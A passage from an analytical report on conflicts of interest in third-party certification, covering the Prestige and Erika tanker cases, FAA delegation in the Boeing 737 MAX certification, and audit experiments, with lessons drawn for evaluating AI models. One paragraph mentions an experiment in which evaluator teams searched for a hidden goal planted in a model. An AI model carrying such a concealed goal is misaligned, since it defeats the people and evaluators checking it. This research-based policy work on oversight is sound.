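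In 2012 France's highest court upheld the criminal convictions of RINA, Total and others for causing pollution. The courts awarded damages of €203.8 million, according to the IOPC Funds (2019), the international bodies that compensate victims of tanker spills. The total consisted of €165.4 million for material damage, €34.1 million for moral damage and €4.3 million for harm to nature. RINA was jointly liable, so victims could in principle have demanded the whole sum from it.

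The Paris appeal court thought RINA could have claimed immunity as Malta's agent but had raised the point too late, according to the IOPC Funds. The highest court instead treated RINA as a provider of services to the ship, a category that an international convention normally protects from claims. The IOPC Funds' *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2025) reports that the court denied RINA this protection because it found that RINA had been reckless.

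### The Prestige

The Prestige was a larger tanker, and ABS had classed it since its launch in 1976. In November 2002 it suffered a structural failure off north-western Spain, broke in two and sank, spilling about 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The American appeal ruling gives an unusually detailed history of the surveys.

In 1997 the Prestige was on ABS's internal watch list of ships that port inspectors had repeatedly detained. A year later, an ABS surveyor recommended downgrading the recorded condition of some ballast tanks, which would have required annual examinations, but ABS did not follow the recommendation. In 2000 another surveyor clashed with the ship's operators over its condition, and Spain later complained that the surveyor's supervisors in Dubai had failed to support him.

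The loss of the Erika had meanwhile prompted ABS to propose stricter rules for old tankers. In a press release in February 2000, ABS called for societies to impose them "immediately". It also announced a systematic review of its records on the 900 ships in its fleet over twenty years old, but never meaningfully carried it out. Other societies rejected, delayed or weakened several of the proposals, and ABS did not adopt any of them alone. It had good reason to hesitate, because an owner facing a more expensive survey could take an old ship to a competitor.

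The Prestige's last Special Survey took place in Guangzhou, China, in April and May 2001, with no more than one surveyor present at a time. A rule requiring two, which ABS had proposed, came into force about six weeks after the survey ended. ABS's Hong Kong office sent summaries of the results to headquarters in Houston. Headquarters renewed the certificate the next day without having received the full gauging report.

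At the final annual survey, in the United Arab Emirates in May 2002, the surveyor did not inspect the tank where the fatal failure began. ABS's rules were stricter for tanks that held only ballast than for tanks that could hold either cargo or ballast, and the failed tank was the second kind. In October 2001, after investigating damage to another tanker, the Castor, ABS had concluded that both kinds needed annual inspection on some older ships, but it had not put this into effect by the time of the survey.

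ABS understood the dangers of old tankers well enough to propose several sensible reforms. It had much more trouble acting on that knowledge, especially when a reform would cost its clients money, and experience building tankers would not have solved that problem.

### Whether the victims could sue ABS

Spain sued ABS for more than $1 billion (*Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping, et al*, 2010). The US District Court for the Southern District of New York held that ABS owed Spain no duty of care, because the two had no relationship that would create one. In 2012 the appeals court left this question open and dismissed the case because Spain hadn't produced enough evidence that ABS was reckless.

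The appeal ruling does not establish that ABS surveyed the ship well. Spain had conceded that American law protects classification societies from claims for ordinary negligence, so it had to prove more serious misconduct. Spain also based its case on decisions by executives in the United States, whereas the surveyors had worked in China and the Emirates.

American judges have had a practical reason for limiting societies' liability. In an earlier case, a cruise company that had paid ABS $85,000 sought $264 million from it over a sunken ship. If societies had to insure every ship they inspected, they would have to charge far more or refuse to inspect old ships. But a society that isn't liable for careless work has less reason to be strict when strictness could lose it a client.

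The French government sued ABS for negligence in Bordeaux in April 2010, seeking €67.5 million in clean-up costs, according to the IOPC Funds (2010). ABS claimed immunity because it had also certified the Prestige for the Bahamas, the ship's flag state. France's highest court rejected that claim in 2019. It held that only a society's work for a flag state can carry immunity, and that France was suing over ABS's classification work for the ship's owner, according to the CML CMI Database.

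In February 2025 the Bordeaux court ruled against France because it had sued after a six-year limit. The 1992 Fund, one of the IOPC Funds, lost its case against ABS for the same reason. Both appealed, and the Fund argued that French law allowed ten years, according to the IOPC Funds (2025). Spain's Supreme Court had already assessed the losses at about €1.44 billion and held the owner's insurer liable for up to $1 billion. By November 2025, 23 years after the spill, no court had ordered ABS to pay anything.

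Victims of a different accident had more success in challenging immunity. The ferry Al-Salam Boccaccio 98, which RINA had classed and certified, sank in the Red Sea in 2006, and more than 1,000 people died. In 2020 the EU Court of Justice allowed survivors and relatives to bring their claim in Italy, as Agence Europe's *Italian companies which certified a sinking Panamanian vessel* reports. A government that asks private evaluators to certify AI models on its behalf should therefore decide in advance whether people harmed by a bad certificate can sue the evaluators.

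### Selling advice to the ships' owners

ABS's for-profit subsidiary, ABS Marine Services, sold owners an extra service called SafeHull, which used a computer program to model a ship's structure and predict where fatigue and corrosion would develop. In 1996 and 1998, Marine Services ran the program on the Alexandros and the Centaur, two tankers built to essentially the same plans as the Prestige. According to Spain, the results showed that parts of the structure were especially prone to damage.

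Senior ABS staff reviewed the results but did not send them to the surveyors of the Prestige, whose owners had never bought an analysis. ABS's chief surveyor later explained that fatigue depends on a ship's cargo, routes and water temperature, so ABS treated each result as specific to one ship. This is a fair reason not to condemn the Prestige based on a model of the Centaur, but a weaker one for not telling its surveyors which corners of the tanks to check first.

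Spain alleged that in August 2002 the Prestige's captain had sent a fax warning of grave defects and asking for an emergency inspection. ABS denied that it had received the fax and ignored it. The court noted that the fax was addressed to the subsidiary, Marine Services, and that there was no evidence that it had reached ABS itself.

The usual remedy for this conflict of interest is to separate advice from certification, but this can keep a safety warning from the people who need it. A one-way rule would avoid this problem. Consultants would have to report serious dangers to the surveyors, but the surveyors would have no part in selling the advice.

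After the Erika sank, ABS proposed making analyses like SafeHull compulsory for older ships. That would have improved the surveys, but it would also have created customers for ABS's subsidiary. Apollo Research faces a similar conflict because it recommends monitoring AI models and also sells a monitor. International rules now bar a society from certifying equipment that it designed, supplied, installed or maintains, but they allow many kinds of advice, so they are less strict than the ban on consultancy for notified bodies.

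### Controls on the societies

The EU has regulated classification societies since 1994, and it tightened the rules after the Erika and again after the Prestige. Under the EU's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009), a society needs recognition from the European Commission before a member state can authorise it to certify ships. A recognised society must apply the same standards to all its ships, whatever flag they fly, according to EUR-Lex's *EU sea safety*.

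The regulation's criteria cover skill and independence. A society must have substantial technical and research staff and publish its own rules. Shipowners, shipbuilders and other businesses that equip, repair or operate ships may not control it. It may not depend substantially on a single company for its revenue. Neither the society nor its surveyors may certify a ship if they have business, personal or family links to the owner.

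The revenue rule works because there are thousands of shipowners, so a large society can lose almost any one of them without serious financial harm. An AI evaluator funded by developers' fees has so few possible clients that it will probably depend heavily on one or two. Applying the same rule to AI would push evaluators towards donations, public money or a common fund.

The Commission inspects each recognised society at least every two years. It can order improvements, withdraw recognition and, for serious or repeated failures, impose fines of up to 5% of the society's average annual turnover from the relevant work. Fines matter because withdrawing recognition from a large society would disrupt thousands of ships, which makes that threat hard to carry out.

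The societies also had to set up an independent body to assess and certify their quality systems. They fund this assessor, so it too is paid by those it audits. But it covers all the recognised societies, and a single society can't easily replace it with a more lenient one. The Commission also inspects the societies itself.

### What happens when an owner changes society

An owner who dislikes an expensive repair order can try to switch to another society. IACS has long had a procedure for such transfers, and the EU regulation makes similar duties binding on recognised societies. The old society must give the new one the ship's complete history, including overdue surveys and repairs, and the new society can't issue its certificates until the owner has dealt with them. Owners therefore can't avoid overdue repairs by switching, although they can still hope that the new society's surveyors will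 be more lenient in future.

Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, used six years of inspection data on 7,500 vessels to test whether owners of bad ships change flag or classification society more often. Their model, a bivariate probit, estimates the chances of the two changes jointly. This allows for the possibility that something the data don't record, such as a sale of the ship, makes both more likely.

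Ships in relatively bad condition and ships that had changed before were more likely to change flag and society. This could be because owners shop for leniency, or because strict societies push out bad ships, which would be a sign that the system is working. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare how strict the old and new societies were with similar ships.

Port inspectors consider a ship's classification society when choosing which ships to inspect, and Cariou and Wolff suggest that owners may switch societies to avoid inspections. Such an owner would want a society that has a good reputation and would accept the ship. Shopping for a certifier can therefore reward strictness if a third party, such as a port inspector, treats the clients of lenient certifiers worse.

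### Port inspections and published records

Countries inspect foreign ships in their ports under regional agreements. The best known are the Paris Memorandum, which covers Europe and Canada, and the Tokyo Memorandum, which covers the Asia-Pacific region. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner fixes it. Under the Paris Memorandum, they also judge whether the ship's classification society was responsible for the defect, and the authorities publish a table ranking the societies by their records.

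When a society ranks poorly, its clients lose time and money. Ports covered by the Paris agreement inspect the lowest-risk ships only every two to three years and high-risk ships about every six months, and the society's record is one of several factors in a ship's risk rating. Insurers and charterers can also see the rankings. The shipowner still pays the society, but now has a reason to want one that finds problems before port inspectors do.

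Evidence is mixed on whether a ship's classification society predicts its detention. *On ship Detentions* (2023) uses monthly data from 2010 to 2021. In the Paris data, IACS membership was a significant factor in detentions, along with the flag, the port region and the type of deficiency. The important factors reported for the Tokyo data included the ship's type, its flag, the port region and the number of deficiencies, but not IACS membership. A statistically significant difference between members and non-members may also be small. And members may have better ships because they can afford to turn bad ones away.

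*On ship Detentions* identifies ports in Spain and Italy as especially strict in Europe, and ports in China and Japan as especially strict in Asia. A society whose clients often call at strict ports will therefore look worse than an equally good society whose clients go elsewhere, unless the published table adjusts for how strict the ports are.

Detentions are also an imperfect guide to accidents. TradeWinds reports a study in which more than 70% of ships involved in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had no port inspection that year. That figure alone doesn't prove that inspectors choose the wrong ships, since many safe ships also went uninspected. But Sabine Knapp, one of the researchers, thinks port authorities put too much weight on flags and past detentions. Her team estimated that better predictions could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss.

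The tables need many inspections to be useful. Suppose 2% is an acceptable rate of detentions for which a society is responsible, and a bad society's true rate is 4%. After 60 inspections, the bad society would have two or fewer such detentions more than half the time, much like an acceptable society. After 1,000 inspections, it could expect about 40, compared with 20 at the acceptable rate, and chance would almost never bring its total down to 20.

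AI evaluators would be hard to rank this way. There are few frontier models and even fewer serious incidents, and many evaluators report on one kind of risk without approving the whole model. Someone independent would have to investigate each incident and decide whether an earlier evaluator should have caught the problem. As with ships, the ranking would need to make some allowance for evaluators who took on the riskiest models, or evaluators would learn to avoid those models.

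Evaluators could build a track record faster by testing models with known flaws, as the four teams did in Anthropic's hidden-goal experiment. A government institute could run such tests with dozens of models and publish how many flaws each evaluator found and how many false alarms it raised. The results would show which evaluators can find planted flaws, but an evaluator that does well on these tests might still be lenient with a paying client.

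## Boeing engineers who certify aircraft for the regulator

In American aviation, many of the people who check whether a new aircraft meets the safety rules work for its manufacturer, whereas classification societies inspect ships that other companies build. These aviation employees act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every design before airlines can fly it. AI developers' staff also test their own companies' models, but the aircraft engineers have the regulator's legal authority when they do their checks.

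This system's best-known failure is the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two planes. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down until the pilots lost control.

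### Why the FAA delegates

Congress lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private individuals, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. A delegated engineer examines a test or an analysis and formally finds that part of the design complies with a rule. The FAA delegates this work because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the agency has too few specialists to check everything itself. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, states that by 2018 four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

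Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who regularly dealt with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it fully implemented in 2009. The ODA lets an experienced manufacturer appoint and manage its own unit of delegated engineers. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and Boeing paid and supervised all of them.

The change spared the FAA's specialists many individual enquiries, but also distanced them from the engineers acting on the FAA's behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities, describes the procedure. Engineers first had to try to resolve any difficulty within Boeing's unit. They could contact the FAA directly only to understand an official method of showing compliance,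 and they had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. OpenAI creates a similar barrier by limiting which employees its outside assessors can speak to freely.

The FAA can dismiss a delegated engineer who does the job badly, but it rarely does. One case under the older system took more than three years. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both that system and the newer one told the Seattle Times that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. He thought this check had disappeared.

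### How MCAS became more powerful

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines and their position on the wing made the aircraft handle differently from earlier 737s in some conditions. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing originally designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and limited each movement to 0.6 degrees.

In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser to 2.5 degrees. MCAS still relied on one sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing had been more cautious with an earlier version of MCAS for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and let the pilot override it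 by pulling back on the controls.

Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time the stabiliser would move a little over 1 degree, which Boeing expected the pilot to overcome. A pilot who needed ten seconds would face the full 2.5-degree movement, which took just over nine seconds, and MCAS could then activate again. On the Indonesian flight, it activated again more than 20 times.

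The assumption came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction to expect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer even when they expected the event. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited this test in internal documents for years but never told the FAA about it, because no rule required disclosure.

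### What the FAA knew

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. It initially kept approval of two safety assessments that covered MCAS, then delegated one to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, two months before it certified the aircraft.

The FAA intended the ODA system to free its own staff to concentrate on new or safety-critical designs. MCAS was both new and safety-critical, but Boeing presented it as a modification of an existing function called speed trim. In June 2013, Boeing employees had warned that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, and a delegated engineer agreed to the plan.

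Boeing later stressed that the team had also decided to keep using the name MCAS. The House committee accepts that the description was technically accurate and that some of the documents Boeing gave the FAA called MCAS new. But the meeting's record shows that Boeing's staff chose the description partly to avoid extra scrutiny and expense. FAA and Boeing staff wrote 88 "issue papers" on particular questions about the MAX, but none specifically addressed MCAS.

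Knowledge of the 2016 redesign was uneven within the FAA:

| FAA staff | What they did | When they learned of the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Test pilots in Seattle | Flew the aircraft to check its handling | During certification |
| Boeing oversight office | Managed certification and supervised Boeing's delegated engineers | After the first crash |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Decided what training pilots needed | After the first crash |

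Hours after Boeing's leaders approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Aircraft Evaluation Group for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know that MCAS had become more powerful. The committee could not establish whether Boeing's pilot knew.

Boeing says it told the FAA about the change many times and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight. This could be true even though others at the FAA didn't know about the change, because the test pilots didn't pass on what they knew. But AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general faulted Boeing for not submitting certification documents about the modifications.

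The DOT Office of Inspector General's later audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The FAA still didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Its draft review at that time identified gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules.

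### Pressure on the delegated engineers

In November 2016, near the end of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its delegated engineers. Of those who replied, 39% reported "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee, whose report describes the pressure as "perceived" in one place and "experienced" in another. The survey covered Boeing's delegated engineers generally, so it can't show how many were under pressure over the MAX. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee they knew of the survey but didn't consider undue pressure a significant issue.

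Other evidence supports the engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure, which it thought might come from conflicting priorities. The FAA's oversight office had interviewed the engineers and required Boeing to take corrective action. Even before the survey, in a settlement that took effect in January 2016, the FAA had made Boeing agree that the two most senior people in its ODA unit would not advocate for the company.

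The committee identified several occasions when delegated engineers knew something important but did not tell the FAA, though this did not always break the rules. These included the simulator test and the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. In another case, an engineer knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft on which a required warning about disagreement between the sensors didn't work.

Some engineers raised concerns within Boeing. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The next year, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft, another questioned the system's repeated activation. Boeing made minor adjustments but found "no real requirement violation". The engineers had asked about problems that later caused both crashes, but their colleagues answered the questions, which never reached the FAA.

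### Independence or expertise

One explanation for the failure is that Boeing's engineers lacked independence. Their employer controlled their pay and careers, many reported pressure, and the 2013 plan shows a delegated engineer going along with a commercial decision. But the engineers who asked about the sensor and the repeated activation weren't afraid to question the design. Boeing's procedures encouraged them to treat a colleague's answer as final, even though the FAA might have disagreed.

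Independence would not have corrected every mistake. In June 2016, an adviser to the delegated engineers asked what would happen if the sensor gave a faulty reading. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. An engineer with no fear of reprisal could also have believed this answer. Some of Boeing's staff misunderstood their own design despite having far more access than any outside evaluator.

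The other explanation is that the FAA had lost the expertise to supervise Boeing. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA's oversight office had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, for about 1,500 delegated engineers at Boeing. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme, and some were new engineers with little airworthiness experience. The FAA also had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, although the safety of MCAS depended on how quickly pilots would react.

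Delegation can make this shortage worse. Engineers who no longer examine designs closely have fewer chances to learn how designs fail, and may be unable to tell which ones need a closer look. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that some FAA engineers might have lacked the technical insight to assess compliance because they had so little involvement. Its members believed that more involvement would probably have led to a safer version of MCAS. This is an informed guess, but it is plausible because the relevant questions were simple enough that Boeing's own engineers had already asked them.

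Expertise at the FAA did not guarantee good decisions, however. Its managers overruled their own specialists about rudder cable protection on the MAX and lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft, the 787. In an FAA survey finished in 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service believed that outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited to the wider survey replied, and dissatisfied staff may have been more likely to reply. Even so, the overruling of specialists shows that independence can fail at the regulator as well as at the manufacturer. The House committee called this failure at the FAA regulatory capture.

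Senate Commerce Committee staff found a similar problem after the crashes. By then the FAA was using its own simulator tests to examine the right question, how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, but the staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

On this evidence, the FAA's poor understanding of MCAS better explains why it missed the danger, though it understood so little partly because Boeing controlled its own engineers. More FAA specialists would have needed accurate information and managers who listened to them to make a difference, and warnings from more independent engineers at Boeing would have helped only if someone at the FAA could understand them.

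### The defence of delegation

Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. Ending delegation would also be very expensive. To replace just a tenth of Boeing's 1,500 delegated engineers, the FAA would have had to add 150 engineers to an oversight office that had 24, and recruit them from a small labour market in which Boeing is a major employer.

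Defenders can point to a strong safety record. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines carried billions of people and had one passenger death. Worldwide, there was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over a five-year period. Many of the aircraft in these figures came from manufacturers whose engineers had helped certify them. A system that routinely approved dangerous designs could hardly have produced these results.

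The record is weaker evidence for the ODA system in particular. Airliners fly for decades, so many of those in service after 2010 were certified under earlier forms of delegation. Good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also prevent deaths. The FAA grounded two of the major aircraft that Boeing developed under the newer system: the 787 in 2013, after battery fires, and the MAX in 2019. The House committee acknowledges that delegation did not cause all the problems with either aircraft.

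Republican leaders on the same committee gave a narrower defence. In Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), they said that the FAA had followed its process and that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate the assumptions behind their decisions. The FAA had followed its process, and the assumption about pilots' reactions did need to change. But the process also needed to change, because it didn't require anyone to tell the regulator about a "catastrophic" simulator result.

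### The 2020 law and its results

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but tried to strengthen both the engineers' independence and the FAA's knowledge:

- Supervisors at a maker of large aircraft face civil penalties if they interfere with a delegated engineer's work.
- Neither the company nor the FAA may stop delegated engineers from speaking directly to FAA staff, and the FAA must assign them advisers.
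- The FAA must approve the people a company selects for its unit.
- Before delegating findings on a critical design feature, the FAA must check the company's assumptions about how people will respond, unless the task is routine.

The last rule would have applied to Boeing's four-second assumption. The act also authorised money for the FAA to recruit engineers and specialists in software and human factors. But it left the delegated engineers on Boeing's payroll, so their careers still depended on the company.

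The inspector general's audit came out two months later, too soon to judge the law. The audit found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure the engineers' independence, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). It also concluded that much work remained on the FAA's certification guidance and processes, Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, urged the FAA to implement the law without delay in a statement from the committee (2021).

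An expert panel required by the act gave a better indication of progress in February 2024. Boeing had reorganised how it managed its delegated engineers, and the panel thought this had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and whom to lay off first. A ban on interference is hard to enforce when an engineer who reports an unwelcome finding can be denied a pay rise a year later, with no proof that the two are connected.

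A month before the panel reported, the cover over an unused door blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts meant to hold the cover in place. This was a manufacturing failure, so it provides little evidence about whether the reform improved the certification of designs, but it did show that Boeing's safety problems had continued after the MCAS crashes. A later audit of 737 and 787 production found weaknesses in the FAA's ability to identify and resolve problems at Boeing, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

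Each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had delegated the power to issue these certificates to Boeing, but took it back for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 the FAA returned part of this work, and the two began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production.

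Because the FAA and Boeing inspected aircraft in alternating weeks, their findings could also be compared. If FAA inspectors regularly found defects in their weeks that Boeing's staff did not report in theirs, Boeing's staff would lack either skill or independence. The comparison would be fairer if nobody at the factory knew in advance who would inspect each aircraft.

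## The Gujarat audit experiment and other tests of who pays the auditor

The failures at PIP, RINA and Boeing each had several causes, so none of them shows how much an auditor's report depends on who pays for it. A two-year experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, provides better evidence. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They changed the audit rules for about half of a group of factories, chosen at random, and had independent engineers check the auditors' readings.

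### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Auditors from a private firm visited each plant in the experiment for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and reported the readings to the regulator. Each audit team needed four people with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, but the rules didn't require them to have run a factory.

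The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

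### New rules for 233 plants

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The old rules continued to apply to 240 of them. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes in 2009 and 2010:

- *Assignment:* they picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- *Pay:* auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
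- *Re-measurement:* staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- *Bonus:* in the second year only, an auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

The researchers measured accuracy by computing (*a* − *r*)/*s* for each pollutant, where *a* is the auditor's reading, *r* is the colleges' reading and *s* is the standard deviation of the colleges' readings for that pollutant. They averaged the results for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged those two figures. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

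Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| Late in the second year | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Airborne particle readings reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
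| The same, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the colleges found.

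About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules affected the average. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

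Increasing government inspections had less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a separate part of the project in which retired officials helped raise the number of inspections from about two to four a year. A preliminary analysis found that the regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

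### Incentive or skill

The new rules didn't work simply by attracting better auditors. The researchers could check this because some firms worked under both sets of rules at once (9 of 42 firms in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). Within the same firm, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules, compared with 15 points across all firms. These firms already had the skill to find violations and used it when the rules gave them a reason to.

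This comparison could be skewed if firms sent their best teams to the plants under the new rules. When the researchers compared each firm's readings with the colleges', the improvement was similar in size but less certain (p = 0.12). Auditors also received nearly twice the usual fee, so audits may have improved partly because auditors could afford the laboratory work. Still, extra income alone should have improved a firm's audits under both sets of rules.

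### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately. They also argue that some of the changes would do little alone. An auditor could take a higher fee and go on inventing readings if nobody re-measured them. Even with re-measurement, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if plants still chose their own auditors.

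Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Plants under the old rules showed no similar jump. The bonus is the most likely cause, but the researchers had to assume that nothing else changed at that moment in one group but not the other.

Re-measurement also seems to have had an effect of its own. Late in the second year, auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, probably because they realised that the colleges might now check those plants too. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

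In Italy, local politicians controlled who audited their municipality's accounts until the government began assigning auditors at random, starting at different times in different places. Vannutelli's *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* found that the affected municipalities significantly improved their budget surpluses and debt repayments. These results don't directly measure honest reporting, but they suggest that how auditors are assigned can matter outside pollution control.

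### Clients who choose but can't bargain over the price

New York State fixes the price of a vehicle emissions test, which from 2007 to 2010 was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Drivers still choose where to go, and most testing stations also repair cars, so a station that passes a driver's car may win years of repair work. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million tests from those years at 11,423 stations in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). They found that failing a test made a driver 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

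The researchers counted each station's competitors within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, allowing for the car's make, model, age and mileage and the station's neighbourhood. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this small increase means that stations passed roughly one more of every hundred cars that should have failed.

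The number of competitors near each station wasn't random, and places with many stations may differ in other ways. But two other comparisons make leniency the most plausible explanation. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by a city government or a utility, didn't become more lenient when there were more other stations nearby. The effect also appeared mainly in cars built before 2001, for which the rules made it easier to hide a fault by clearing the car's computer.

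New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits of its testing stations in 2010 and suspended or revoked 175 licences, yet stations facing more competition still tended to be more lenient. So a fixed fee didn't remove the conflict of interest while the client could take other business elsewhere. Accenture's consulting practice with Anthropic creates a similar problem. The study is also a reason for caution about creating more AI evaluators to compete for developers' business, since new stations responded to competition more strongly than established ones, perhaps because they had few loyal customers.

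### What changes when the client pays

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher at first. After S&P also began charging companies, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average and the difference disappeared.

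Both agencies rated the same bonds, so a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. On average, the increase lowered a bond's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, so the bias was modest but valuable to issuers.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same change more favourably. After agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of agencies that charged investors. Higher ratings from issuer-paid agencies also predicted higher future profits. The paper suggests that a contract encourages a company to share private information with the agency, so S&P may have raised some ratings because it had learned good news.

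This is the best evidence here that payment by the client can do little harm, or even some good. Issuers' fees may still have caused some bias, however. Full access to private information should lower some ratings as well as raise others, so the one-sided change suggests either that S&P was lenient or that companies shared mostly good news. Ratings could also become better at distinguishing safe companies from risky ones while being slightly too generous overall. An AI developer might share more with an evaluator it pays, but METR obtained confidential records from Anthropic without charging a fee.

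Who pays the auditor also appears to matter in factory inspections. Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check their suppliers' factories for violations such as child labour and blocked fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Auditors reported 6.5 violations on average. They reported about 0.6 fewer, or 8%, when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did.

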